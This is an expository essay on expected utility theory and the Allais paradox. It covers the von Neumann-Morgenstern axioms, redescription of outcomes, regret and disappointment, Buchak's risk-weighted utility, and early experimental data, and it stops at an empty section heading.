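# Utility functions, paired gambles and bets offered by a trusted predictor

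## Bets, utility functions and what it means to have one

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices: what an agent (usually a person, but in principle anything that can deliberate and act) should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. For choices whose results are uncertain, the orthodox answer is expected utility theory. On this view a rational agent attaches a number to each possible outcome, weights the number by the outcome's probability, adds up, and takes the option with the highest total. One way to probe that answer is to offer people choices between gambles and check whether any set of numbers could lie behind what they pick. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known test of this kind in 1953, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Allais Paradox* (2008), adjusted the amounts to make the arithmetic easier. Here is the first choice in that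 version:

- 1A: $24,000 for certain.
- 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and a 1/34 chance of nothing.

And here is the other:

- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, and a 66% chance of nothing.
- 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, and a 67% chance of nothing.

Readers new to the problem may want to answer both questions before going on, preferably as they would with real money at stake. Neither question has a wrong answer on its own. Any problem comes from the combination of answers, and readers will need some vocabulary to see it.

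### From a ranking to a scale

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of prizes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a gamble with all the probability on one prize. A preference compares options, and A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A. If the agent also finds A at least as good as B, it is indifferent (A ∼ B); if not, it strictly prefers B (A ≺ B). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, while many economists identify it with the choices themselves or with a disposition to make them. The difference matters for any test that uses bets, because the tester sees only choices. Someone who takes 1A may prefer it, or may have been indifferent and picked at random.

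A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how much the agent values it. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

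If the three numbers are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. An ordering of outcomes is therefore not enough to rank gambles, and the gaps between the numbers have to be meaningful too.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using an agent's preferences between gambles to measure the gaps between utilities. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. We offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the two seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam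 at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both scales carry the same information, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The zero and the unit are conventions, and choosing them fixes everything else.

### The axioms and the theorem

The holiday procedure assumes that the agent already ranks lotteries by expected utility. In work published in the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what conditions preferences must meet for the procedure to succeed. Four conditions are sufficient. In the notation below, {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and A, B and C may themselves be lotteries.

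- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. The comparisons line up without cycles.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B. Some mixture of the worse and the better option is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any C and any p greater than 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing both options with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

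There is also a technical assumption that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances of each outcome.

People have doubted each of these axioms. Completeness seems doubtful when the options are very different in kind. Continuity seems to require that an agent would accept some small enough probability of death to gain $10, and many people say they never would. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats in its entry on decision theory, is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence matters most for paired gambles. The idea is that a preference between two lotteries should depend only on where they differ. If a coin flip decides whether the agent gets to play, and the consolation prize is the same whichever game the agent chooses, then neither the flip nor the prize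 should affect which game the agent wants to play.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. They also proved that u is unique up to a positive linear transformation, which means that any other function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way has the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

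The holiday example shows why the axioms are enough. One lottery gives Bangkok or Amsterdam on the toss of a fair coin. By continuity, Bangkok is exactly as good as some mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam, in this case a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing Bangkok with that mixture. The resulting lottery gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff equals the expected utility of the original lottery on the scale from 0 to 1: ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0 = 3/8. The same steps reduce any lottery to a mixture of the best and worst outcomes, and an agent that obeys the axioms prefers the mixture with the larger chance of the best.

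The theorem supports choosing by expectation in a different way from the more familiar appeal to the long run. If somebody faces the same bet many times, with independent results, the average payoff is very likely to be close to the expected payoff, so choosing by expectation tends to work well. But the offer of $24,000 comes only once. The theorem doesn't rely on repetition, so it applies equally to a single choice. Its force depends entirely on whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms.

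### Three claims about having a utility function

"This agent has a utility function" can mean several things, and arguments about bets go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Having a utility function can mean that the agent ranks outcomes. Nearly everyone offered Yudkowsky's gambles ranks $27,000 above $24,000, and $24,000 above nothing. If a ranking of a finite set of outcomes is complete and transitive, we can assign the outcomes numbers that preserve its order. As the umbrella case showed, though, these numbers don't determine how the agent ranks gambles. The ranking of the three sums is compatible with any pair of answers to the two questions.

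Having a utility function can also mean that some function represents the agent's choices. This is very easy to satisfy. If an agent's ranking of the four gambles is complete and transitive, we can number the gambles from worst to best without referring to their prizes. With enough freedom in describing outcomes, we can go further. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post proposed a utility function that is normal except for an overriding rule that whatever is called "1A" beats whatever is called "1B", and whatever is called "2B" beats whatever is called "2A". The commenter conceded that nobody could write such a function down in advance, but said that it exists. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts the general point that, for any pattern of behaviour, we can imagine an agent who has a basic desire to behave in just that way and maximises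 expected utility by doing so.

Bets can test a stronger claim, that the agent maximises the expectation of a utility function over outcomes, where we have fixed in advance what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are amounts of money, the same three utilities, for $0, $24,000 and $27,000, have to account for the answers to both questions, so we can't give $24,000 a separate utility when it appears in 1A.

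Whether a utility function fits someone's preferences can depend on how the outcomes are described, as in an example that Schwarz takes from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utility function fits her preferences, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two utilities, and an average cannot exceed both numbers. Her preferences are still reasonable, since she cares about fairness, and they fit the theory once the outcomes include whether a child got the treat by a fair procedure.

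Schwarz acknowledges that this repair creates a problem. To measure the mother's utilities by the holiday method, we would have to ask how she feels about a lottery whose prizes include "Ben gets the treat, and not by lottery", but no such lottery is possible. So the more freely we let outcomes include facts about how the agent came by them, the fewer lotteries the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction can use, and the less we can learn from any bet. A tester who wants a verdict has to defend a particular list of outcomes. Cash prizes may make that look easier than it is.

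Even an agent that passes every test might not have a utility function in any deeper sense. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that if we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, we can also represent it in other ways, such as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and failing to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility lists several replies, including the stipulation that having a utility function just is having the right preferences. That stipulation is good enough for studying bets, since the dispute over paired gambles is about whether an expected-utility representation exists at all.

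### Why caution about money is no violation

Many people who take 1A say they would rather be safe. 1B pays about $26,206 on average, so they give up roughly $2,206 in expected money for certainty. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the axioms don't constrain how utility varies with money, and an extra dollar may be worth less to someone who already has many.

The idea is much older than the axioms. In his 1738 essay *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, Daniel Bernoulli held that the value of a risk depends on the utility of the gain to the particular person, and that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from an equal gain. He gave as an exception a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom.

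In an example from Schwarz, someone prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000, although the lottery pays £200 on average. If £0 has utility 0, £100 has utility 1 and £1,000 has utility 4, the lottery's expected utility is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. This is less than 1, so the cautious choice maximises expected utility. On a graph of utility against money, these numbers lie on a curve that flattens as it rises (a concave function). Economists usually model risk aversion as this curvature.

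The same treatment works for 1A. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $27,000 has a utility of 1, then 1A beats 1B whenever the utility of $24,000 is above 33/34, or about 0.97. If utility rose in a straight line with money, the utility of $24,000 would be only 24/27, or about 0.89. The curve therefore has to bend quite sharply, so that the last $3,000 contributes less than 3% of the utility of the whole sum. For some people it surely does. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined needing $20,000 for housing and food, in which case either prize would cover the need and the extra $3,000 would add little.

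Curvature may not explain most of the caution that people show. Matthew Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, grants that it probably accounts for much of our dislike of large financial risks, but doesn't think it can explain all risk aversion. Schwarz objects on conceptual grounds that how fast extra money loses its value to a person and how much that person minds risk seem to be separate facts. Someone could value every penny as much as the last and still avoid gambling, and someone else could enjoy the thrill of a bet while caring less and less about each further pound. The theorem has only one curve to represent both facts. That is a limitation, but it gives no reason to call 1A a mistake, since a single cautious choice always fits some utility function.

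### What a stated bet takes for granted

So far, the probabilities have been part of each gamble's definition, and the theorem covers only options defined this way. An actual bet is proposed by an offerer, who also states the odds and pays out. An agent that takes the bet at face value accepts that the stated odds are true, that the offerer will pay the prize, and that the offerer has not acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

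If the agent doubts the stated odds, its choice is evidence about its preferences over a different gamble from the one described. Schwarz gives the example of someone who picks an apple over a banana because they falsely believe the banana is made of wax. The choice is no evidence that they like apples better than bananas, and people can be similarly wrong about which lottery they are being offered. An offer can also change what the agent believes. Anyone seriously invited to choose between peace in Syria and a lottery with peace in Syria among its prizes would learn something startling about what whoever made the offer can deliver.

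Doubt about payment matters most for 1A, because its $24,000 is certain only if the offerer is sure to pay. For someone who sees a small chance of a trick, 1A is also a gamble.

The assumption about forecasts is the easiest to miss, because dice and lottery tickets never violate it. A die lands the same way whichever option the player has picked. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the condition is P(s) = P(s | A), which means that the probability of each state s is the same whether or not we take into account that the agent performs act A. Newcomb's problem breaks this condition, because a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. When the condition fails, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the expected-utility sum.

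## What a pair of gambles can show about a utility function

Suppose that someone takes Yudkowsky's two offers at face value. The zero of a utility scale is a convention, so we can set u($0) = 0. An agent that maximises expected utility then prefers 1A to 1B if

u($24,000) > 33/34 × u($27,000),

and it prefers 2A to 2B if

0.34 × u($24,000) > 0.33 × u($27,000).

Dividing both sides of the second line by 0.34 gives the first line again, so both choices depend on whether the utility of $24,000 is more than 33/34, or about 97%, of the utility of $27,000. Preferring 1A implies that it is, but preferring 2B implies that it isn't, so no pair of utilities fits both preferences. This combination is the Allais pattern, and many people choose it. The opposite combination, 1B with 2A, is inconsistent for the same reason.

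The result holds for every utility function, whether or not utility flattens as money grows, and even if the agent doesn't like money. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on the declining value of extra dollars, as Yudkowsky stresses in *The Allais Paradox*.

Choosing A both times or B both times always fits some utility function. An agent that values every dollar equally takes B both times, because the average payoff is higher for 1B than for 1A and higher for 2B ($8,910) than for 2A ($8,160). Desperate need can explain taking 1A, but it makes taking 2B harder to explain. The commenter who needed $20,000 for housing and food would take 1A. As another commenter replied, someone who needs the money to survive should also take 2A, because a chance of an extra $3,000 doesn't make up for a greater chance of dying.

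A single choice between two different gambles is always consistent with some utility function. To construct one, we can give each prize a utility equal to its probability in the chosen gamble minus its probability in the rejected one. The chosen gamble's expected utility then exceeds the other's by a sum of squares, which is positive because the gambles differ. For someone who took 1A, this gives $24,000 a utility of 1, $27,000 a utility of −33/34 and $0 a utility of −1/34. Those tastes would be peculiar, since they rank $0 above $27,000. If we also require that more money is better, a single choice can be inconsistent with every utility function, but only when the rejected gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. An example is taking a 33% chance of $24,000 over a 34% chance of $27,000. Neither of Yudkowsky's questions offers such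 a pair.

The test has one small gap. If the utility of $24,000 is exactly 33/34 of the utility of $27,000, the agent is indifferent both times and might pick 1A and 2B by chance. A tester can rule this out by adding a dollar to the winning prize in each rejected option and asking again. If an agent that likes money still picks 1A and 2B, it was not indifferent.

### Why the two questions share a threshold

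The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a preliminary round added. Suppose a player has a 34% chance of getting through that round and receives 1A or 1B only if they do. Choosing 1A then gives a 34% chance of $24,000, which is 2A. Choosing 1B gives a 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33 chance of $27,000, which is 2B. In the other 66% of cases the player gets nothing either way, so by the independence axiom anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should prefer 2A to 2B.

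This argument also relies on the assumption that only the overall chances in a two-stage lottery matter. In a historical study also called *The Allais Paradox*, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2019) points out that the choices alone don't show which of the two assumptions an agent has violated. Most decision theorists blame independence. Mongin thinks their most influential reason may be the pragmatic one that rival theories are easier to develop if they keep the assumption about two-stage lotteries.

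Allais's own pair involves independence in a slightly different way. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million French francs. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, gives a version in dollars with the same probabilities. The first choice is:

- 3A: $1 million for certain.
- 3B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million, and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is:

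- 4A: an 11% chance of $1 million, and an 89% chance of nothing.
- 4B: a 10% chance of $5 million, and a 90% chance of nothing.

An expected-utility maximiser prefers 3A if

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0).

The same agent prefers 4A if

0.11 × u($1m) + 0.89 × u($0) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.90 × u($0),

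and subtracting 0.89 × u($0) leaves exactly the same condition as before. With u($0) = 0, the agent should take A both times if $5 million has less than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million, and B both times if it has more. The Allais pattern is 3A with 4B, and again no utility function fits it.

We can see what cancels by imagining that someone draws one of 100 numbered balls to settle the gambles:

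| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| 3B | $5m | $0 | $1m |
| 4A | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 4B | $5m | $0 | $0 |

The two choices look identical if we cover the last column. Within each choice, that column is the same whichever option the agent takes, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The American statistician Leonard Savage made this reasoning into an axiom, the sure-thing principle, by which a preference between two acts depends only on the states of the world where their results differ. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) observe in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that the table adds something to Allais's problem. The original gambles specify only the chances of each prize, while the table also links a prize in one gamble to a prize in another through a particular ball, which matters for regret.

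The two pairs also differ in design. Yudkowsky's second question multiplies all the chances of winning by 0.34, which makes it what economists call a common-ratio problem. Allais replaced an 89% chance of $1 million, common to both options, with an 89% chance of nothing, which makes his a common-consequence problem. Expected utility theory treats the two problems alike, but some rival theories don't.

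### What Allais was arguing

Mongin argues that Allais meant his pair of gambles to challenge expected utility theory as a standard for rational choice, though accounts of decision theory often present the pair as evidence that the theory misdescribes how people behave. In May 1952 the leading decision theorists met in Paris, where Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson defended the theory and Allais attacked it. Hardly anyone there defended it as a description of behaviour. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining what real people do, and defended it as a standard for what they ought to do. Allais agreed that the dispute was about what people ought to do. On the fringes of the conference he trapped Savage into violating the theory with one or more choice problems, probably including the famous pair, which he published in 1953.

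Mongin reconstructs the argument of Allais's 1953 article in four steps. First, everyone agrees that expected utility theory is false of "the real man", so the dispute concerns "the rational man". Second, appealing to the axioms cannot settle that dispute, because we can ask whether a rational person has to obey each one. Third, Allais offered an abstract definition of rationality, on which a rational person ranks the options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a gamble that gives worse chances across the board. These three requirements are too weak to imply expected utility theory, and the Allais pattern satisfies all of them. Fourth, because a defender of the theory could object that this definition begs the question, Allais added an "experimental definition of rationality", which relies on observing the choices of people we have independent grounds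 to consider rational. The paired gambles belong to this last step.

Allais gave two reasons why a rational person might choose 3A and 4B. The simpler one is that a very prudent person may care a great deal about making sure of a large gain, which is possible only in the first choice. The other is that chances can complement each other. An 11% chance of $1 million can be worth more to the agent when the other 89% also brings $1 million than when it brings nothing, because in the first case the agent is certain to be rich.

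The second reason directly contradicts independence. Ordinary goods can complement each other because people have them at the same time, like a left and a right shoe. But only one ball will come up, so a defender of independence can say that the agent never has the 11% and the 89% together. Allais's side has to answer that the agent chooses before the draw, when all 100 balls are still possible, and may reasonably care about how the possibilities fit together. Neither position is incoherent, and the algebra doesn't settle which is right.

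Mongin thinks Allais's two reasons show that a rational person may choose this way, but not that rationality requires it. Giving weight to certainty is like having a utility curve of a particular shape, which the usual standard of consistency neither demands nor forbids. Mongin also finds in Allais a conception of rationality that applies to people more than to choices. A rational person, in this sense, follows general rules and is prepared to answer for them. By that standard, someone who understands the case for independence and still chooses 3A and 4B, on the principle of securing a large gain when one is available, has not made a slip. Yudkowsky disagrees, and treats the feeling in favour of certainty as evidence about human psychology and only indirectly about rationality. His main argument is that the pattern can cost an agent money, which is a separate question from whether a utility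 function fits it.

### Redescribing the outcomes

People who choose 1A and 2B may object that we have left something out of the algebra, as several commenters on Yudkowsky's post did. One said they might take 1A to avoid having to explain how they lost $24,000 on a gamble. Another pointed out that someone who takes 1B and loses knows that 1A would have won, while someone who takes 2B and loses can tell themselves that they would probably have lost anyway. If so, getting nothing is worse in the first question than in the second, and it shouldn't have the same utility in both.

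Suppose, then, that plain nothing still has utility 0, but that nothing after refusing a sure $24,000 has utility −c. The agent now prefers 1A if

u($24,000) > 33/34 × u($27,000) − c/34,

or equivalently if c is greater than 33 × u($27,000) − 34 × u($24,000). The second question contains no sure prize, so its threshold stays where it was. Take an agent for whom $27,000 has utility 1 and $24,000 has utility 0.96. It prefers 2B, since 0.96 is below 33/34, and it also prefers 1A as long as c is greater than 0.36. Both answers now maximise expected utility.

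However, c has to be large, because it affects only one case in 34. For this agent, c has to exceed a third of the value of the top prize. If every dollar counts equally, c has to exceed 33 × 27,000 − 34 × 24,000 = 75,000, so the embarrassment of losing in 1B would have to be worse than losing $75,000.

Feelings may not be the best candidate for the missing ingredient. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook on maximising expected utility, imagines someone facing Allais's choices near the end of their life. The draw will happen after their death, and the money will go to their children, who will never know about the choice, so nobody will feel regret or frustration over it. But someone who likes predictable outcomes might still show the Allais pattern. Schwarz suggests that such a person cares about having run an avoidable risk, and that we should include this in the outcome. Getting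 nothing after turning down the sure prize then includes having run an avoidable risk, while getting nothing in the second choice does not, because no safe option was available.

This is a reasonable description of many people, and it explains why they would reject the charge of inconsistency. It also makes the test much less informative, because the same method can make any choices look consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates this with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these preferences unless we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Ranking the first at the top and the second at the bottom removes the cycle. All four combinations of answers to Yudkowsky's questions would pass the test in the same way.

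Schwarz accepts this consequence and replies that many respectable theories are untestable without background assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players in the world chess championship want to win, and some moves would then conflict with expected utility theory. This is a good reply for anyone who has independent evidence about what the agent wants, but a tester who has only two answers about gambles has none.

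### Which redescriptions are legitimate?

The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His paper *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) distinguishes two positions in the tradition of David Hume. An extreme Humean holds that no preference or pattern of preferences can be irrational, while a moderate Humean holds that some patterns are irrational even though no single preference is. Most decision theorists are moderates in this sense. If redescription has no limits, every pattern becomes acceptable and the moderate position is no different from the extreme one.

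Filipović discusses two examples of how this is supposed to work. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go climbing. Broome allows a distinction between staying at home and staying at home as a coward, since it makes sense to mind being a coward. Filipović's character Herb wants only a high return on his investments, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because of how he feels about each comparison. This seems like the sort of case a limit should exclude.

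Broome's limit lets us distinguish two kinds of "nothing" in the paired gambles only if it is rational to find "nothing" worse after refusing a sure prize. But that is more or less what Allais and his opponents disagreed about. Filipović finds a similar circularity in a variation on Maurice's case, in which Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he would feel silly turning down a climb and then watching a documentary about mountains. To decide whether this feeling justifies a distinction, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying at home, but we can't know that without already knowing whether Maurice can rationally treat the outcomes as different. So Broome's limit may be correct, but it doesn't give a tester an independent way to reach a verdict.

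Another option is to ask what the agent actually cares about. The philosopher James Dreier objected to Broome that an agent might have had no such reason for its choices, and that a justification we invent for it would then be irrelevant. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, consider actual preferences the best of the proposed criteria, though they doubt that people can report such fine distinctions reliably. A tester could at least vary the circumstances. If people who say they fear embarrassment still choose 1A and 2B when nobody will find out, embarrassment was not the whole reason.

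Baccelli and Mongin also argue that if regret explains the Allais pattern, we should be able to apply a proper theory of regret to every outcome and check whether the pattern follows. In the table of balls, someone who draws ball 11 gets nothing from 3B or 4B, where 3A or 4A would have paid $1 million, so the regret is the same in both choices. On balls 1 to 10, the A options leave the agent equally short of $5 million in both choices. An agent that tries to minimise its greatest possible regret will therefore choose the same letter twice. The commenter who said that a loser in 2B could find consolation was relying on the loser not knowing what the other option would have paid. Baccelli and Mongin note that a well-known theory of regret by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden does produce the pattern, but only by assuming that separate draws settle the two gambles.

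Disappointment works better than regret. Regret compares a result with what another option would have given, and disappointment compares it with what the same gamble might have given. Suppose that $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 1.2. The expected utilities are 1 for 3A and 1.01 for 3B, and 0.11 for 4A and 0.12 for 4B, so an expected-utility maximiser takes B both times. Now suppose that when a result falls short of the gamble's expected utility, the agent also loses three quarters of the shortfall. Averaged over the possible results, 3A still scores 1, because it can't disappoint, while 3B falls to about 0.996. 4A falls to about 0.037 and 4B to 0.039, so the agent chooses 3A and 4B.

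(Baccelli and Mongin use a different rule to make this point, on which the agent compares the worst results of each gamble. That rule actually selects 4A, since 4B raises higher hopes and so has the more disappointing worst result. Their general point survives if we average instead.)

But this explanation makes the value of a prize depend on the rest of the gamble, which independence and the sure-thing principle exclude. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a theory of these feelings can't both keep the principle and explain the pattern. Writing each degree of disappointment into the outcomes would avoid the conflict, but they reply that this saves the axioms only in a trivial sense. Once the zero in 3B differs from the zero in 4B, the second choice is no longer the first choice with a common part replaced, so the axioms no longer apply to the pair.

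They also doubt that the zeros should differ. We can treat 3B and 4B as each giving an 11% chance of entering a further lottery, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. A player who enters that lottery and loses has missed $5 million in either case, and it no longer matters what would have happened in the other 89% of cases. The player therefore seems to have no reason to be more disappointed in one case than in the other. This is a fair objection to an explanation based on disappointment, but it has less force against Schwarz's version, which depends on what the agent refused at the start and not on anyone's feelings.

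### Keeping the utility of money and dropping the expectation

The other main response keeps the outcomes as plain sums of money and changes the rule for combining them. Like Schwarz, Buchak worries that a single utility curve has to represent both how quickly extra money loses its value to a person and how much that person minds risk. Buchak's example is Bob, who enjoys a second $50 as much as the first but would still rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100.

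Attributing all such caution to the curve also leads to absurd predictions about larger bets. Buchak cites a result of Rabin's about someone who, at any level of wealth, would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. If a flattening utility curve explains the refusal, this person must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

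Buchak therefore adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. A risk function r represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst result. It takes a probability and returns a number between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. For a gamble with a worse prize x and a better prize y, where p is the chance of y, the risk-weighted expected utility is

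u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and each dollar adds the same utility, a coin flip for $100 is worth $25, because a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of 1/4. With more than two prizes, we start with the utility of the worst and add the gain in utility from each step up to the next prize, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that prize. Economists including John Quiggin and David Schmeidler developed similar rules in the 1980s. Economists call these rules rank-dependent because a prize's weight depends on its place in the order from worst to best. Buchak's version keeps the agent's beliefs about probabilities separate from its attitude to risk.

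Here is how the rule handles Allais's pair when r(p) = p². Let u($0) = 0 and u($1m) = 1, and write v for u($5m). The sure million in 3A scores 1. In 3B the agent has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of going on to $5 million, so the score is

0.99² + 0.10² × (v − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 × (v − 1).

This is less than 1 when v is below 2.99. In the second choice, 4A scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and 4B scores 0.10² × v = 0.01v, so the agent prefers 4B when v is above 1.21. The agent therefore shows the Allais pattern whenever $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million. If v is 2, for example, the scores are 1 and 0.9901 in the first choice, and 0.0121 and 0.02 in the second.

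The pattern appears because the weight of a percentage point depends on the starting probability. Raising a chance from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021 to its weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, more than nine times as much. Under ordinary expected utility, both increases add 0.01. One of Yudkowsky's commenters had proposed a bonus for certainty. Another asked whether a probability of 0.999 would get the bonus too and, if so, what function would relate the bonus to the probability. A risk function is one answer to that question.

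Squaring p can't produce the pattern in the $24,000/$27,000 pair, however. The agent prefers 1A if u($24,000)/u($27,000) is above (33/34)², which is about 0.942. It prefers 2A if the ratio is above 0.33²/0.34², which is the same number. Squaring therefore lowers the threshold equally for both questions, and any other power of p would also keep the two thresholds equal.

A risk function with a different shape, r(p) = p/(2 − p), does allow an agent to choose 1A and 2B. The threshold is then 33/35, or about 0.943, in the first question and about 0.965 in the second, and an agent whose utility ratio lies between these numbers makes both choices. The same function also yields the pattern in Allais's pair if v is between about 1.11 and 1.38. Neither case requires regret, but both still require a utility curve that flattens sharply.

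To get the pattern in Yudkowsky's pair from someone like Bob, for whom every dollar counts equally, we need a more extreme function such as r(p) = p/(5 − 4p). The four gambles are then worth the following sure amounts:

| Gamble | Sure amount of equal value |
|---|---|
| 1A | $24,000 |
| 1B | about $23,447 |
| 2A | about $2,242 |
| 2B | about $2,421 |

This Bob would also accept as little as $17 instead of a coin flip for $100. A tester can check this too, because the same risk function has to account for all his choices.

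The freedom to choose a risk function makes two answers less informative. Even the unusual combination of 1B and 2A fits some risk function, such as r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², if the utility ratio is between about 0.976 and 0.999. So all four combinations of answers are compatible with Buchak's theory, just as they are with unlimited redescription. But Buchak's theory still excludes some choices between sums of money, which unlimited redescription does not. An agent that follows the theory never prefers a gamble that, for every sum, has a lower chance of paying at least that much. With enough further questions, a tester could find out whether one utility function and one risk function fit all the answers.

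Buchak considers the rule rational as well as realistic. On this view, two people can agree about how good and how likely each prize is, and still reasonably disagree about whether to secure a decent minimum or try for the maximum. Expected utility theory requires both of them to go by the average. If its defenders appeal to independence, they need a further argument for why an agent should obey it, because that is the axiom in dispute.

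The two ways out may be less different than they seem. In a 2022 blog post, Schwarz mentions work by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that rewrites Buchak's model with the ordinary expected-utility rule and a restricted kind of utility function. Schwarz prefers to develop theories in that form, but concedes that Mongin and Baccelli may be right that it is impractical for regret. The same agent can therefore have a utility function for money whose expectation it doesn't maximise, and another, over more detailed outcomes, whose expectation it does. We couldn't tell which description to use from any answers to the two questions.

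## What people choose when they are given the pairs

Allais collected the first data himself. The economist Bertrand Munier, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, says that most people who answered Allais's questions around the Paris conference chose 3A and 4B. About 65% of the colleagues and students who later filled in a questionnaire made similar choices.

The best-known figures come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who put questions of this kind to students and university staff in their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family lived on about 3,000 pounds a month. Here is the first choice in one of their pairs:

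- 5A: 2,400 for certain.
- 5B: a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400, and a 1% chance of nothing.

And here is the second, which has the same odds as Yudkowsky's 2A and 2B:

- 6A: a 34% chance of 2,400, and a 66% chance of nothing.
- 6B: a 33% chance of 2,500, and a 67% chance of nothing.

Of 72 people, 82% chose 5A and 83% chose 6B. Kahneman and Tversky also gave 95 people a common-ratio pair of choices. In one, 80% chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. In the other, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

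All the prizes were hypothetical. Kahneman and Tversky defended this by assuming that people often know how they would really choose and have no special reason to hide it. Their reported percentages are also inconsistent. If 82% chose 5A and 83% chose 6B, at least 65% must have chosen both, but the paper gives 61%. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko tried to reconstruct the individual answers and got minus three people for the opposite combination, 5B and 6A. They attribute this to rounding or a reporting error, and excluding the experiment barely changes their results.

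### When the pattern appears and when it reverses

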